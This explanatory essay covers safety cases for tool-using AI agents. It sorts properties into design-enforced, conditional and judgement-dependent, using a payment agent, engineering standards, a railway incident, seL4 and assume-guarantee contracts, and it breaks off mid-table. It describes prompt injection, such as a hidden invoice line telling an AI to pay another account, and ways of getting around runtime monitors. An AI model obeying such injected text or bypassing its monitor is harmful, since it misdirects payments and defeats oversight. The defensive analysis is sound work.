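# What a Safety Architecture for AI Agents Guarantees, and What Depends on Other Components and Human Oversight

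## Safety cases, agent systems and three kinds of safety property

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that acts through tools such as email, payments or code execution. Its safety architecture is the arrangement of components around the model that limits, checks or records what the agent does. Anyone deciding whether an agent is fit for use can ask its developers for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

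Claims in a safety case can depend on the architecture, on other components or on human oversight. The architecture itself can enforce a spending limit. Whether a payment reaches the right company may depend on a database that somebody else maintains, and assurance that a new payee is genuine may depend on how carefully a manager reviews the request. If the safety case does not distinguish these claims, readers will tend to assume that all of them are as well supported as the strongest one, and the people who run the agent will not know which databases or managers its safety depends on.

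### From model output to an effect in the world

A language model outputs text. To turn one into an agent, developers give it descriptions of tools, and its output can then include tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that specifies a tool and its arguments, such as the payee and amount for a payment. The call has no effect until the harness, an ordinary program around the model, finds it in the output and runs the matching function with whatever passwords and permissions the function needs. The harness then adds the result to the text from which the model continues, and the cycle repeats, often for many steps.

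*AGATE* (2026), a runtime defence for agents, divides this path into three layers. The model context holds prompts, documents, files, memory and messages from other agents. The harness assembles that context and dispatches the calls. The host assets are the files, credentials, processes and outside destinations that a call can change. The threat model assesses security by what happens to these assets, so a statement in the model's output that a payment is safe, or that somebody approved it, does not affect the assessment.

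The weak point is the model context, where the user's instructions and a stranger's email arrive as the same kind of text. The model cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that redirects it from its user's instructions. For example, an invoice might contain a line in white type instructing any AI system to pay a different account. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested *Kairos*, a monitor that sits outside the agent, against such attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in agents' tasks. The attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against an agent with no defence and 2.7% of the time with the monitor, which is a large improvement but not a guarantee.

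*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the model to a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but the post argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should reduce the risk and the damage instead of hoping for a fix. A cautious architect therefore assumes that the model will one day output exactly the call an attacker wants, and works out what would happen next.

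### A payment agent

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its invoice inbox. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an entry in the supplier register (a database of suppliers and their bank accounts, which the finance staff maintain) and sends a request to a payment service. The payment service is a small program outside the model. It holds the only credential for a dedicated bank account and takes the payee's account number from the register, never from the email. It rejects any payment that would take the day's total above a cap, say £20,000. When an invoice comes from a company that is not in the register, the agent drafts a new entry, and the service cannot pay that company until a manager accepts the entry.

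Researchers have built systems close to this one. In *Trident* (2026), an agent that has to pay a caterer looks it up in trusted vendor records. A monitor then permits one payment to the account in the record, using no language model for this step. An email with an altered account number does not redirect the payment, because the payment rule accepts only an account from a vendor record. If the agent proposes a call that the policy for its task does not cover, the monitor can pass the decision to the user. The design therefore relies on accurate vendor records and on the user's judgment.

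### What a safety case contains

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own. The regulator would set goals, and the operator, who knows the plant, would have to argue that it met them. The paper acknowledges that the record is mixed. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 showed how a safety case can become mere paperwork, and critics point out that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Industries adopted them largely because they seemed sensible.

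The words "in a stated setting" are important. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that we can discuss a mechanism's safety only together with its environment, because that is where the hazards are. For the payment agent, the environment includes the bank, the register, the manager and anyone who can send an email to the inbox.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the main parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Context and assumptions limit what the claim means. Context sets its scope, and an assumption is a condition that the argument relies on but does not establish.

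Many engineers draw all this in Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, gives each part a shape:

| GSN element | Shape | Example for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The agent pays out at most £20,000 a day |
| Strategy (the argument) | Parallelogram | Argument over every route by which money can leave the account |
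| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Test report on the payment service |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | One company, one dedicated account |
| Assumption | Oval with an A | The bank takes orders for this account only from the payment service |
| Justification | Oval with a J | The company can absorb a loss of £20,000 |

Arrows with solid heads, called SupportedBy in the standard, run from a goal to the strategies, smaller goals and solutions beneath it. Arrows with hollow heads, called InContextOf, attach the context, assumptions and justifications at the side. (Large cases split into modules, each with its own diagram.) An assumption covers the whole argument below the point where it attaches, so much of the argument can depend on one oval near the top. The standard defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated" statement. It can mark a matter that another party has to settle,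 according to a guide to the notation by Adelard, a safety consultancy.

GSN has limits that matter for agents. The standard states that drawing an argument does not make it true. The core notation has a single symbol for assumptions, so "the register is correct" and "the manager will spot a fake company" appear as identical ovals, although checking them takes quite different methods. Lee and colleagues point out that an outside company may update the language model without the system's owner having any say. Such an update can suddenly invalidate a claim that depends on how the earlier model behaved in tests, but the £20,000 cap does not depend on that behaviour.

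### Sorting properties by what would have to fail

A simple test sorts safety properties: ask what would have to fail for the property to fail.

Even if a malicious email has complete control of the model's output and makes it request a hundred payments, the payment service refuses any payment that would take the day's total past £20,000. The company could lose more in a day only if the service's counter failed or the service lost its exclusive control of the account. The cap is a *design-enforced property*, meaning that the architecture's own mechanism maintains it whatever the model outputs, provided the engineers built the mechanism correctly.

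A *conditional property* holds only if a component outside the architecture's own mechanism behaves as assumed. One example is that payments go to the right supplier. The payment service looks up the supplier's account number in a register, so if a clerk mistyped the number or a fraudster changed it, the service will pay the wrong account even when it works correctly.

The manager decides whether to accept a new supplier. Software can ensure that no entry takes effect before somebody clicks "accept", but a fake company with plausible paperwork will get onto the register if the manager does not look into it. Keeping the register to genuine suppliers is therefore a *judgement-dependent property*, which holds only if a person notices, understands and decides correctly.

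*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a system that involves all three kinds of property. Its example task is to send the public part of a private report to Alice once. A monitor checks each tool call. Its core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. The monitor marks the single permitted send as used before the mail tool runs, so a retry fails even if the first attempt never arrived. Alice's address comes from a designated directory, and *Agenra* acknowledges that a compromised directory can return the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its rule. If the application also requires human approval, the monitor checks that the approval exists and that no earlier call has used it, but it cannot check whether the reviewer judged well.

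The result of the test depends on the wording of the property. "Every payment goes to an account in the register" is design-enforced for the payment agent, but "Every payment goes to the company we owe" is not, because the agent could pick the wrong supplier from a correct register. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tried 50 attacks of this type, in which the value comes from a trusted source but the user never asked for it. A check on where values came from let all 50 through. Their own check, which also compares each value with what the user requested, stopped all 50. A stricter alternative also stopped all 50 but rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks. In the payment agent as described, only the model matches invoices to suppliers, so the assumptions should include "the model matched correctly" as well as "the register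 is correct".

Hempel and colleagues divide the safety properties of Kairos in much the same way. Confinement means that every effect of the agent goes through the monitor, and that an effect the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside. They claim this holds even if the agent is fully hostile. Authorization is the goal that the monitor releases no effect it should have stopped. This depends in part on a language model or a person who decides doubtful cases, and whom they trust "to be benign, but not to be correct", so they state explicitly that authorization is not guaranteed.

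Design-enforced properties are appealing because they require little of the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that simple, conventionally engineered guards can give strong assurance for a whole system with only weak assumptions about its AI components. That seems right for something like a spending cap, but it is much harder to see what simple guard could distinguish a genuine new supplier from a well-prepared fake.

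### What "design-enforced" still assumes

The cap would also fail if the payment service had a bug. In computer security, the components whose failure could break a guarantee like this are called the trusted computing base. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes it as a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, separate from a much larger amount that can misbehave without breaking security. Failures in that larger part still have effects, because they may deny access that the system should have granted, but they never grant access it should have denied. For example, if the payment agent's model breaks down, invoices go unpaid but the cap still holds.

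The cap's trusted computing base includes the payment service's code, the machine and operating system it runs on, the stored running total, the clock that decides when a new day begins, and the bank's refusal to take orders from anyone else. The bank belongs to another organisation, so a strict author would list it as an outside condition, but the cap depends on it either way. Similarly, the AGATE threat model states that leaving most of its harness out of the trusted computing base does not remove the dependence on the parts that intercept calls and deliver approvals.

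An administrator also has to enter the cap correctly. According to the *Glossary* of the US Department of Defense's (1985) evaluation criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book, enforcement depends on the mechanisms and also on "correct input by system administrative personnel of parameters". If an administrator enters £200,000 by mistake, the payment service will enforce that cap. The short definition that NIST, the US standards agency, now lists includes the mechanisms but not the administrators.

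The cap does not limit spending if money can leave by a route that avoids the payment service. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called for complete mediation, meaning that every access to a protected resource must pass through the check that governs it. This requirement covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and they were suspicious of systems that remember an old permission to save time. In the payment agent, complete mediation fails if a developer leaves the bank password in a file that the agent can open, or if the agent can run a script that contacts the bank directly. Hempel and colleagues observe that many agent defences check only the tools the developers declared. Complete mediation then depends on how someone set up the system, because the mechanism no longer provides it. Kairos avoids this by running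 the whole agent inside a virtual machine, but its confinement still depends on the monitored channels being the only ones, the host and monitor being correct, and the model supplier not colluding with the attacker.

Even a mathematical proof doesn't cover everything. The proofs in Agenra assume that the agent makes one call at a time. The payment service could have the same weakness. If two requests arrive together, each might check the total before either adds to it, and both would go through. Agenra also relies on unproved Python code to pass calls to the proved core.

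All three kinds of safety property rest on trust, but they differ in what has to be trusted and how it could be checked. A list of trusted components does not always show these differences. The list for *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, includes the Python interpreter, the storage system, the operating system and the human operator who accepts an approval. Engineers can read a small payment service line by line, which Saltzer and Schroeder recommended because flaws in protection do not show up in normal use. They can audit a register against outside records. Nobody can inspect a manager's attention in advance, so engineers can only measure how often people in that position make the right decision.

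An enforced rule may also be insufficient. For example, an agent can pay £19,000 every day to a fraudster in the register without breaching its cap. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most existing systems check single actions and that none reliably ensures at scale that the whole task is safe. In aviation, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the earlier step of checking that the requirements covered all the hazards. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor.

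## How established safety and security standards record assumptions

Suppliers in older fields face the same problem as the author of the payment service. A chip maker does not know which car its chip will go into, and a firewall developer does not choose who will administer the firewall. Engineers in IT security, car making, railway signalling and software verification have therefore developed ways to record the assumptions a component's guarantee depends on and who must make them true.

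### Security targets

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as operating systems and smart cards. The developer writes a document called a security target, and an independent laboratory evaluates the product against it. *Developer intro to CC* (2024), by the evaluation laboratory atsec, outlines this document. An early part defines the security problem by listing threats, assumptions and the organisation's security policies. The next part sets out the solution as two lists of objectives, one for the product and one for its operational environment, and explains how both relate to the problem.

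An assumption is usually a single sentence. Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022) gives examples such as that the administrators' consoles will be in a restricted area, that the product will not connect to an untrusted network, and that users will not write down their passwords. For each assumption, the developer must state at least one objective that the product's environment has to meet to uphold it. For example, if the assumption is that users have enough training, the objective requires the customer to train them.

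Evaluators test the product and examine its design to see whether it meets its own objectives, but they take the environment's objectives as met, and the assumptions are "not tested in any way". This is because checking takes time and money, another evaluation may already have covered a neighbouring component, and the method suits IT development better than a customer's premises and staff.

The customer therefore has to make the assumptions true. In one of the standard's examples, an operating system is secure only if outsiders can reach it through a single protocol, so the customer buys a firewall and configures it to allow only that protocol. In another, the environment has to ensure that administrators do not behave maliciously, so the customer writes penalties into the administrators' contracts. If the assumptions do not hold, the product may be unable to provide all its security functions,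 and the customer will not learn this from the evaluation.

Developers may make assumptions only about the environment, not about how the product itself behaves, because evaluators must check that behaviour. The developer of the payment service, for example, could not list "the running total is correct" as an assumption. If evaluators cannot get the evidence they need about a third-party component, the developer places it in the environment and adds an objective that it works as intended. A language model that an agent's developer rents from another company would probably be treated this way. This discloses the dependence, but it also means that a developer could make an evaluation easier by drawing the product's boundary tightly and leaving the difficult parts outside. Evaluators have some defence, since they can object to assumptions that are unrealistic for that type of product.

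Common Criteria groups its example assumptions by whether they concern other parts of the product, physical surroundings, people or connections. The assumptions about people come closest to judgement-dependent properties, but the examples are mostly about training, clearance and obedience. According to a definition quoted in Common Criteria's *Errata / Interpretation for CC:2022* (2025), security targets typically assume that administrators follow the stated policies "at all times". Even this demanding assumption would not cover errors of judgement by someone who follows every policy.

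### Components built before the car

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, has to cover parts that suppliers design years before the car is designed. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip maker Microchip's safety documents, defines a "safety element out of context" as a safety-related element that its supplier does not develop for a specific item (a particular vehicle system). The standard's guidance volume has a separate clause on such elements, with use cases (ISO, 2012).

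The supplier makes informed guesses about what the vehicle will demand, writes them down and develops the part to suit them. According to *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), by the testing company Intertek, the part comes with a list of assumptions of use, such as timing constraints and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle. A separate list covers the part's surroundings, including its interfaces, electrical characteristics and communication protocols. The supplier also writes a safety manual that explains to the carmaker how to integrate, configure, test and validate the part.

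Microchip requires the system integrator to verify and fulfil all of the assumptions. Suppose a chip's safety claim assumes that a separate monitor will restart the chip within ten milliseconds if it stops responding. The integrator has to show that the car contains such a monitor and that it is fast enough. If the monitor is too slow, the supplier's evidence does not apply to this car, because the supplier validated the chip only under the assumed conditions. The integrator then has to change the design or find other evidence that the slower monitor is adequate.

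Electronic Specifier's trade-press article *Components taken out of context* reports that many component makers were highly critical of this at first, but that most now routinely produce the required documents and lists of assumptions. This is reasonable evidence that even reluctant suppliers can write such statements, but it doesn't show how good the statements are.

### Application conditions on the railway

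Railway engineers have the most detailed rules for a single entry. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, calls these entries "safety-related application conditions". The 2018 edition, which the Dutch standards body published as NEN (2018), requires each condition to have a unique identifier, a named receiver (such as an installer or a maintainer) and a link to at least one hazard. If nobody can name a hazard that would result from breaking the condition, either it is not an application condition or the hazard analysis is incomplete. The receiver must also be able to understand the condition without looking up other documents.

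The standard distinguishes safety cases for a generic product, for a class of applications and for one specific installation. A safety case that builds on another inherits its conditions. Each inherited condition must be either closed, with evidence that the new system fulfils it, or exported to the next receiver, and the safety case is incomplete if any condition is left unresolved. Conditions that matter for continued safe operation pass to the railway's operator or maintainer, who also needs a plan for monitoring whether the original assumptions still hold in service. The final safety case may conclude only that the system is adequately safe "subject to compliance with the specified application conditions".

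A new edition is replacing this one. According to BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), European standards bodies approved it in April 2026 and will withdraw conflicting standards by 31 May 2029. BSI lists no main change to application conditions, and the 2024 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) kept the clause on managing them.

### One assumption, from supplier to signaller

An incident in Wales shows how an assumption can get lost along this path. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), reconstructs the incident's history in detail.

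The Cambrian lines have no lineside signals. Since 2011, a computer called the radio block centre has sent each train its permitted speed. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions in another system, GEST, which sends them to the radio block centre. The radio block centre restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, and each restart erased the restrictions from its memory, so GEST had to send them again. However, the supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed GEST to safety integrity level 2, and the speed data needed level 4, which corresponds to about one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

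To close the gap, Ansaldo's designers added a check in which signallers would compare the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list after every restart, before letting trains run normally. This check is useful only if the screen gets its data by a different path from the one that uploads the restrictions. Otherwise, one fault can stop the upload and leave the screen looking normal.

Nobody wrote that assumption down as a requirement. Ansaldo's engineers in France prepared the specifications, and a team in Spain wrote the software. The specifications required the display to match the data in the radio block centre but did not mention separate paths, and RAIB thinks the Spanish team was probably unaware of the need for them. A single thread (one strand of the running program) did both jobs, and the validation tests did not include a failure of that thread.

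The system's reviewers had a chance to catch this. The standard at the time already prescribed a safety case for a reusable product, and under the guidance to a companion standard, that safety case should define the conditions in which the product meets its safety target. Ansaldo never wrote one for GEST. Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent assessor, noticed that it had seen no full assessment of the French version on which the Welsh GEST was based, and put this issue in its most serious category. It closed the issue after receiving a review by SNCF, the French railway. Network Rail, which owns and runs the line, countersigned a safety report that relied on the French version but did not mention that its design was unfinished.

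The French project then switched to memory that survives a restart, so staff there no longer needed to check anything. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales but considered it unnecessary because the Welsh signallers were checking the screen.

Just after 23:00 on 19 October 2017, the radio block centre restarted. The GEST thread failed, probably because of a corrupted database, so the radio block centre received no speed restrictions. The screen still showed the data from before the restart, with a green flag marking every restriction as active. The signallers followed their usual process and resumed the service. The next morning, the drivers of the first three trains reported nothing. The fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction near a level crossing at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported the fault. No accident resulted.

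Safety after a restart had looked like a judgement-dependent property, and the signallers did what their procedure required. What failed was a condition underneath their judgement, that the screen would show them the truth. The 2018 railway standard includes a template for application conditions that has room for such an assumption. The entry below is an illustration of how someone could have filled it in:

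| Field in the template | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | GEST-07 |
| Title | Independent data for the signallers' check |
| Origin | Decision to rely on a visual check after a restart |
| Hazard | A train exceeds a temporary speed restriction |
| Receiver | GEST software designers |
| Text | The screen must show what the radio block centre holds, using a data path that shares no software with the upload |
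| Verification | Make the upload fail during a restart and confirm that the screen warns the signallers |

Strictly speaking, this is a requirement on GEST itself, not on its surroundings. Under Common Criteria, the supplier could not have assumed it was met, and evaluators would have had to check it. The railway standard recommends tracing and verifying application conditions the same way as safety requirements, so the form would work for both. The last row is probably the most useful, because a tester could have carried it out without knowing how the software worked.

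After the incident, control centre staff began forcing a second restart after each automatic one and using a separate data logger to confirm the upload. This procedure provides roughly the independence that the software lacked. RAIB also recommended a technical solution so that signallers would not need to make this check. In March 2024, the rail regulator reported in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024) that it had closed the last two of RAIB's five recommendations, more than six years after the incident.

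RAIB believes that a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the design fault. That supports writing conditions down, but it is a judgement about what would have happened in one incident. The incident also shows that a requirement achieves little if assessors accept a substitute, since the rules called for a product safety case and the system went into service without one.

### Dependencies between modules

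The Welsh safety case relied on an argument from another project, and that project then changed its design. Goal Structuring Notation has an extension for recording such dependencies between modules of a large safety case.

The main device is the away goal, which Adelard's *Modular GSN extension* defines as a reference to a goal in another module. It carries the name of that module, according to SCSC's *GSN and SACM*, which maps the notation to a related standard. In the payment agent's safety case, the claim "payments reach the right supplier" might rest on an away goal, "entries in the supplier register are correct", that points to a module belonging to the finance department. The module's owner has to provide the supporting argument. This is clearly better than an oval containing the words "the register is correct", because readers can see who is supposed to have established the claim.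 By contrast, an away assumption only repeats an assumption from another module, but it shows readers that two arguments depend on the same unproved statement.

If a module's author does not yet know which other module will support a goal, they can mark the goal as one that a contract will support. A contract is a separate module that records which goals in one module support which goals in another. An integrator who replaces one supplier's component with another's can rewrite the contract without changing the rest of the argument. Until someone writes the contract, the diagram shows a gap beneath the goal.

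The weakness of this notation is that it only produces a drawing. An away goal to a French module would have shown the Welsh assessors where to look, but it would not have alerted them when the French engineers changed their memory design. Someone would have had to reopen the French module and compare. With formal contracts, a tool can check one component's guarantee against another's assumption. Software support for the notation is also uneven. According to its *Standard support*, the open-source tool gsn2x fully covers the core notation but does not support module interfaces or contracts between modules.

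### The assumptions behind a proof

In all these methods, the list of assumptions is only as complete as the people who write and review it make it. The developers of seL4 have some help with this from a computer. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Its developers have proved that its C code behaves as specified, with a computer checking each step of the proof. On some types of processor, the proof extends to the binary code that runs.

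seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proof's assumptions for technical readers who know nothing about formal verification. Each short entry names a part of the system, explains what the proof takes for granted about it, and sometimes gives its size. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct on ARM processors, and it leaves out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. The developers have reviewed these parts by hand. The proof also assumes that the hardware works to its specification and runs within its operating conditions.

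Whoever builds a system on seL4 must make sure that some of the proof's assumptions hold. Certain devices can write to memory directly, bypassing the protection that the kernel manages. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or do not misbehave. If a builder adds one, its driver must also be formally verified for the proof to carry over. Otherwise a faulty or malicious driver could make the device overwrite the kernel, and the proof would no longer describe the running system. This would be a failure of complete mediation, as that term was used for the payment agent.

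The developers are also unusually frank about what they have not established. They assume that their model of the hardware includes every channel through which information could leak, but write, "We know this not to be the case," since the proof does not cover leaks through timing. They say this affects only the proof of confidentiality, not the proofs of correct function and integrity. This is more useful than a general disclaimer, because a user who cares only about integrity can ignore the problem. On virtual memory, they say readers must trust them to have identified all the necessary conditions, because the machine does not enforce completeness at that point.

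The list of assumptions can get shorter. For example, seL4's developers once had to trust the compiler, which turns C code into binary code, but they no longer have to where they verify the binary itself. The list also depends on the version in use. According to the project's overview of its proofs, not every property is available on every platform and configuration, so users have to look up their own configuration in a list of verified ones.

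A computer checks that all the C code is accounted for. *Which code is verified?*, a post on the seL4 forum, explains that every piece of C code in the verified file has a proof, has an explicit assumption about it, or is never called by the kernel. If any piece meets none of these conditions, the proof fails. No such check is possible outside the code. seL4's developers acknowledge that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to validate them by other means.

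### Do integrators check what they receive?

There seems to be no published study of how often integrators verify the assumptions suppliers give them. The available evidence is mostly professional opinion, and it is not encouraging.

*Safety-Related Application Conditions* (Bitsch, Feucht and Gough, 2009) warns that using the railway version of these conditions can easily lead to difficulties. The 2018 railway standard lists several. Suppliers declare conditions that better design would have made unnecessary, or that nobody could reasonably apply. Some conditions are unclear because of language problems. Worst of all, people sometimes believe they have applied a condition when they have not. Members of the standards committee had probably seen these problems happen, but the list gives no frequencies. For cars, *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) examines similar difficulties in dividing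 safety work among carmakers, their direct suppliers and chip makers.

*SEooC is no longer about safety its about liability and blamethrowing*, an opinion piece from the functional safety consultancy exida, argues that safety manuals and assumptions of use "are simply not being read" because even a basic vehicle has more safety documents than its engineers have time to read. It also argues that suppliers write the manuals and assumptions mainly to settle who is liable. The piece gives no figures, and exida has some interest in this conclusion because it sells help with functional safety. The point about volume is still plausible. The railway standard advises keeping the list of conditions to the minimum necessary and warns that an item with many conditions can take a lot of work to integrate.

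These standards and documents are good evidence that stating assumptions explicitly is practical. Suppliers in several industries write such statements for complex products, and authorities can require them. Ireland's rail regulator, CRR, lists application conditions among the documents a project can use to describe its interfaces. But none of this shows that the statements prevent accidents. Railways that use application conditions also have independent assessors, strict design rules and decades of experience, and a good safety record could come from any of these. Comparing similar systems with and without explicit conditions would help, but no such comparison seems to exist.

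In a more modest study, researchers could count how many application conditions from a few dozen installed signalling systems have evidence of closure, then inspect the equipment to see how many of those closures they can confirm. This would be feasible because each condition already has an identifier and a named receiver, so the researchers would know whom to ask.

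## Assume-guarantee contracts and how conditional guarantees combine

Formal contracts that a tool can check are called assume-guarantee contracts. Each is a pair of conditions, C = (A, G). If a component's environment satisfies the assumption A, the component ensures the guarantee G. The idea began with the preconditions and postconditions that programmers attach to functions, and engineers later extended it to cars, aircraft and other systems that combine software and machinery. The standard reference is the monograph *Contracts for System Design* by Benveniste, Damm and colleagues (2018).

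### When the assumption fails

Incer Romeo (2022), in *The Algebra of Contracts*, builds the theory from behaviours. A behaviour is a record of one possible run, such as a day's register entries, payment requests and payments. A component M is the set of behaviours it can display. A and G are also sets of behaviours, namely those that meet each condition. M satisfies the contract if each of its behaviours lies in G or outside A:

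M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

Take the payment service from the running example. Let A be "the register holds every supplier's true account number" and let G be "every payment goes to the true account of the supplier named in the request". There are four possible cases:

| Register correct? | Payments reach the named suppliers? | Does this behaviour satisfy the contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
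| No | Yes, by luck | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |

In the last row, a fraudster has altered the register and the company has lost money, yet the payment service has kept its contract. The guarantee covers only days on which the register is correct, so on that day it is still true but rules nothing out. An engineer could truthfully report that the service met its contract all year, but readers couldn't tell from that report whether suppliers got paid.

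If a contract means only "if assumption A holds, then guarantee G holds", and A can never be true, every component satisfies the contract, including one that does nothing. Cimatti and Tonetta (2014), in *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*, therefore object to this reading. They treat A as a requirement on the environment, so an architecture that does not meet it is incorrect. A safety case needs this stricter reading because it requires someone to show that A holds.

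### Replacing a component

If the company replaces its payment service, the new service is a safe substitute if its contract refines the old one, meaning that it assumes no more and guarantees no less. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), which uses computer-checked proofs, first puts each contract in a standard form by widening G to G ∪ ¬A. The same components and environments still satisfy the contract. In this form, the new contract C₂ refines the old contract C₁ if A₂ contains A₁ and G₁ contains G₂.

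For example, a new service might also ask the bank whether the account belongs to the named supplier, and pay only if the bank confirms it. Its payments go to the right account if either the register or the bank's answer is correct. This is a weaker assumption, so the new contract refines the old one. Another service might copy the register each night to save time. It would also have to assume that no account number changes during the day, so its contract does not refine the old one, no matter how good its code is.

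Cimatti and Tonetta criticise an earlier method that compared only the components' behaviour and ignored the environment. The method let a designer "refine" a contract by strengthening its assumption, so a supplier could deliver a part that formally met its specification but required more of its environment.

### Two components together

The register can have its own contract. Its assumption A₁ is "everything the finance staff enter is correct and current", and its guarantee G₁ is "the register holds every supplier's true account number". The payment service's assumption A₂ is the same statement as G₁, and its guarantee G₂ is "every payment goes to the true account of the supplier named in the request".

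Combining two contracts produces a contract for the whole system. According to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), it is the strongest contract that the system satisfies whenever each component satisfies its own. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives its assumption as:

(A₁ and A₂) or (A₁ and not G₁) or (A₂ and not G₂)

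The last two terms describe runs in which a component broke its contract. The environment does not have to prevent these, since a correct component never produces them. Suppose A₁ holds. If the register works, G₁ holds and therefore so does A₂, which puts the run in the first term. If the register does not work, the run is in the second term. Either way, A₁ alone satisfies the combined assumption. A₂ does not need to be assumed separately because it follows from the register's guarantee. The company is left with one conditional guarantee: if everything the finance staff enter is correct and current, every payment goes to the true account of the supplier named in the request.

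This works only because G₁ implies A₂. Suppose the finance department instead checks account numbers once a quarter and guarantees only that each entry was correct at the last check. If a supplier has changed banks since then, the guarantee still holds but the payment service's assumption is false. Both departments could describe their part as "the register is correct" and never notice the gap. Writing the two statements formally makes it visible. The combined contract then needs another assumption, that no supplier has changed accounts since the last check, and someone has to be responsible for that assumption.

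For a system with many parts, Cimatti and Tonetta reduce the check to two kinds of proof. The parts' contracts must together imply the system's contract, and each part's assumption must follow from the system's assumption and the other parts' contracts. This rules out a circular argument in which the register is correct if the payment service reports errors, and the payment service reports errors if the register is correct. Both statements could be true while the register is wrong and the payment service doesn't report errors.

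Their example is an aircraft's wheel brakes. The system guarantees that the brakes respond within 10 time units of a change at the pedal, assuming that two redundant pedal signals always agree and that at most one fault occurs. The researchers split the system into hydraulics and a control unit, then split the control unit into two redundant computers and a switch. Their tool, OCRA, generated the necessary proofs and revealed that an earlier formal version of the same example had left out some details. This is modest evidence that computer checking finds gaps that specialists miss.

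Incer Romeo describes how a manufacturer could use this method to divide work among suppliers. If the suppliers' contracts together refine the contract for the whole product, each supplier can build its part independently and the parts will fit. But the mathematics does not establish the outermost assumption and, like Goal Structuring Notation, has no separate category for assumptions about people's judgement.

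### Language models as components

Assume-guarantee contracts are hard to apply to a language model because nobody can write a useful guarantee for its output that always holds. The program around the model therefore has to check each reply before acting on it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how well 40 popular open-source agents do this at 496 places where they call a model.

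Each constraint was graded by how strongly the program enforces it. A prompt-only constraint is a request to the model, and nothing checks whether the model complies. For a code-checked constraint, the program tests the model's reply and rejects or repairs a bad one. A capability-bound constraint holds because the part of the program it applies to cannot break it, for example because that part never gives the model the relevant tool. Of the constraints in the prompts and request settings, 67% were prompt-only.

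To judge whether the checks were adequate, the researchers had one AI agent describe what each call had to achieve and another derive the necessary constraints without seeing the code. A separate agent extracted the constraints that the code actually enforced. Although 82% of the call sites had checks before and after the call, the programs did not fully enforce 63% of the expected constraints, and only 5.3% of the call sites satisfied all the constraints expected of them. One program, STORM, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it accepts the topic if the reply is "no" in lower case.

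The 63% figure depends on what the agents and the human reviewers (three of the paper's authors) considered necessary. The attack results are harder to dispute. The researchers identified 60 exploitable weaknesses and triggered 38 of them in the programs' own code. Small patches that enforced the missing constraints stopped all 38.

### ContrAgent

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies contracts to an agent's whole sequence of tool calls. Its system, ContrAgent, sits between the agent and its tools. Without using a language model, ContrAgent runs simple tests on each call, such as checking which tool the agent called, whether an argument matches a pattern, how many calls the agent has made and what permissions the user has.

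The contracts combine these tests with words about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One contract might require approval before any refund and limit refunds to $42. If the agent gets approval and then tries to refund $50, ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves. A guard that checked each call in isolation could enforce the limit but would miss a refund made before approval.

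To separate a failed assumption from a violated guarantee, ContrAgent divides its tests into those that the agent's own actions decide, such as its calls and their arguments, and those that the environment decides, such as tool results, user input and permissions. Assumptions may use only tests on the environment. ContrAgent tracks the two halves of each contract separately and gives one of three verdicts:

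| Verdict | Meaning during a run |
|---|---|
| IDLE | The assumption has failed and cannot recover |
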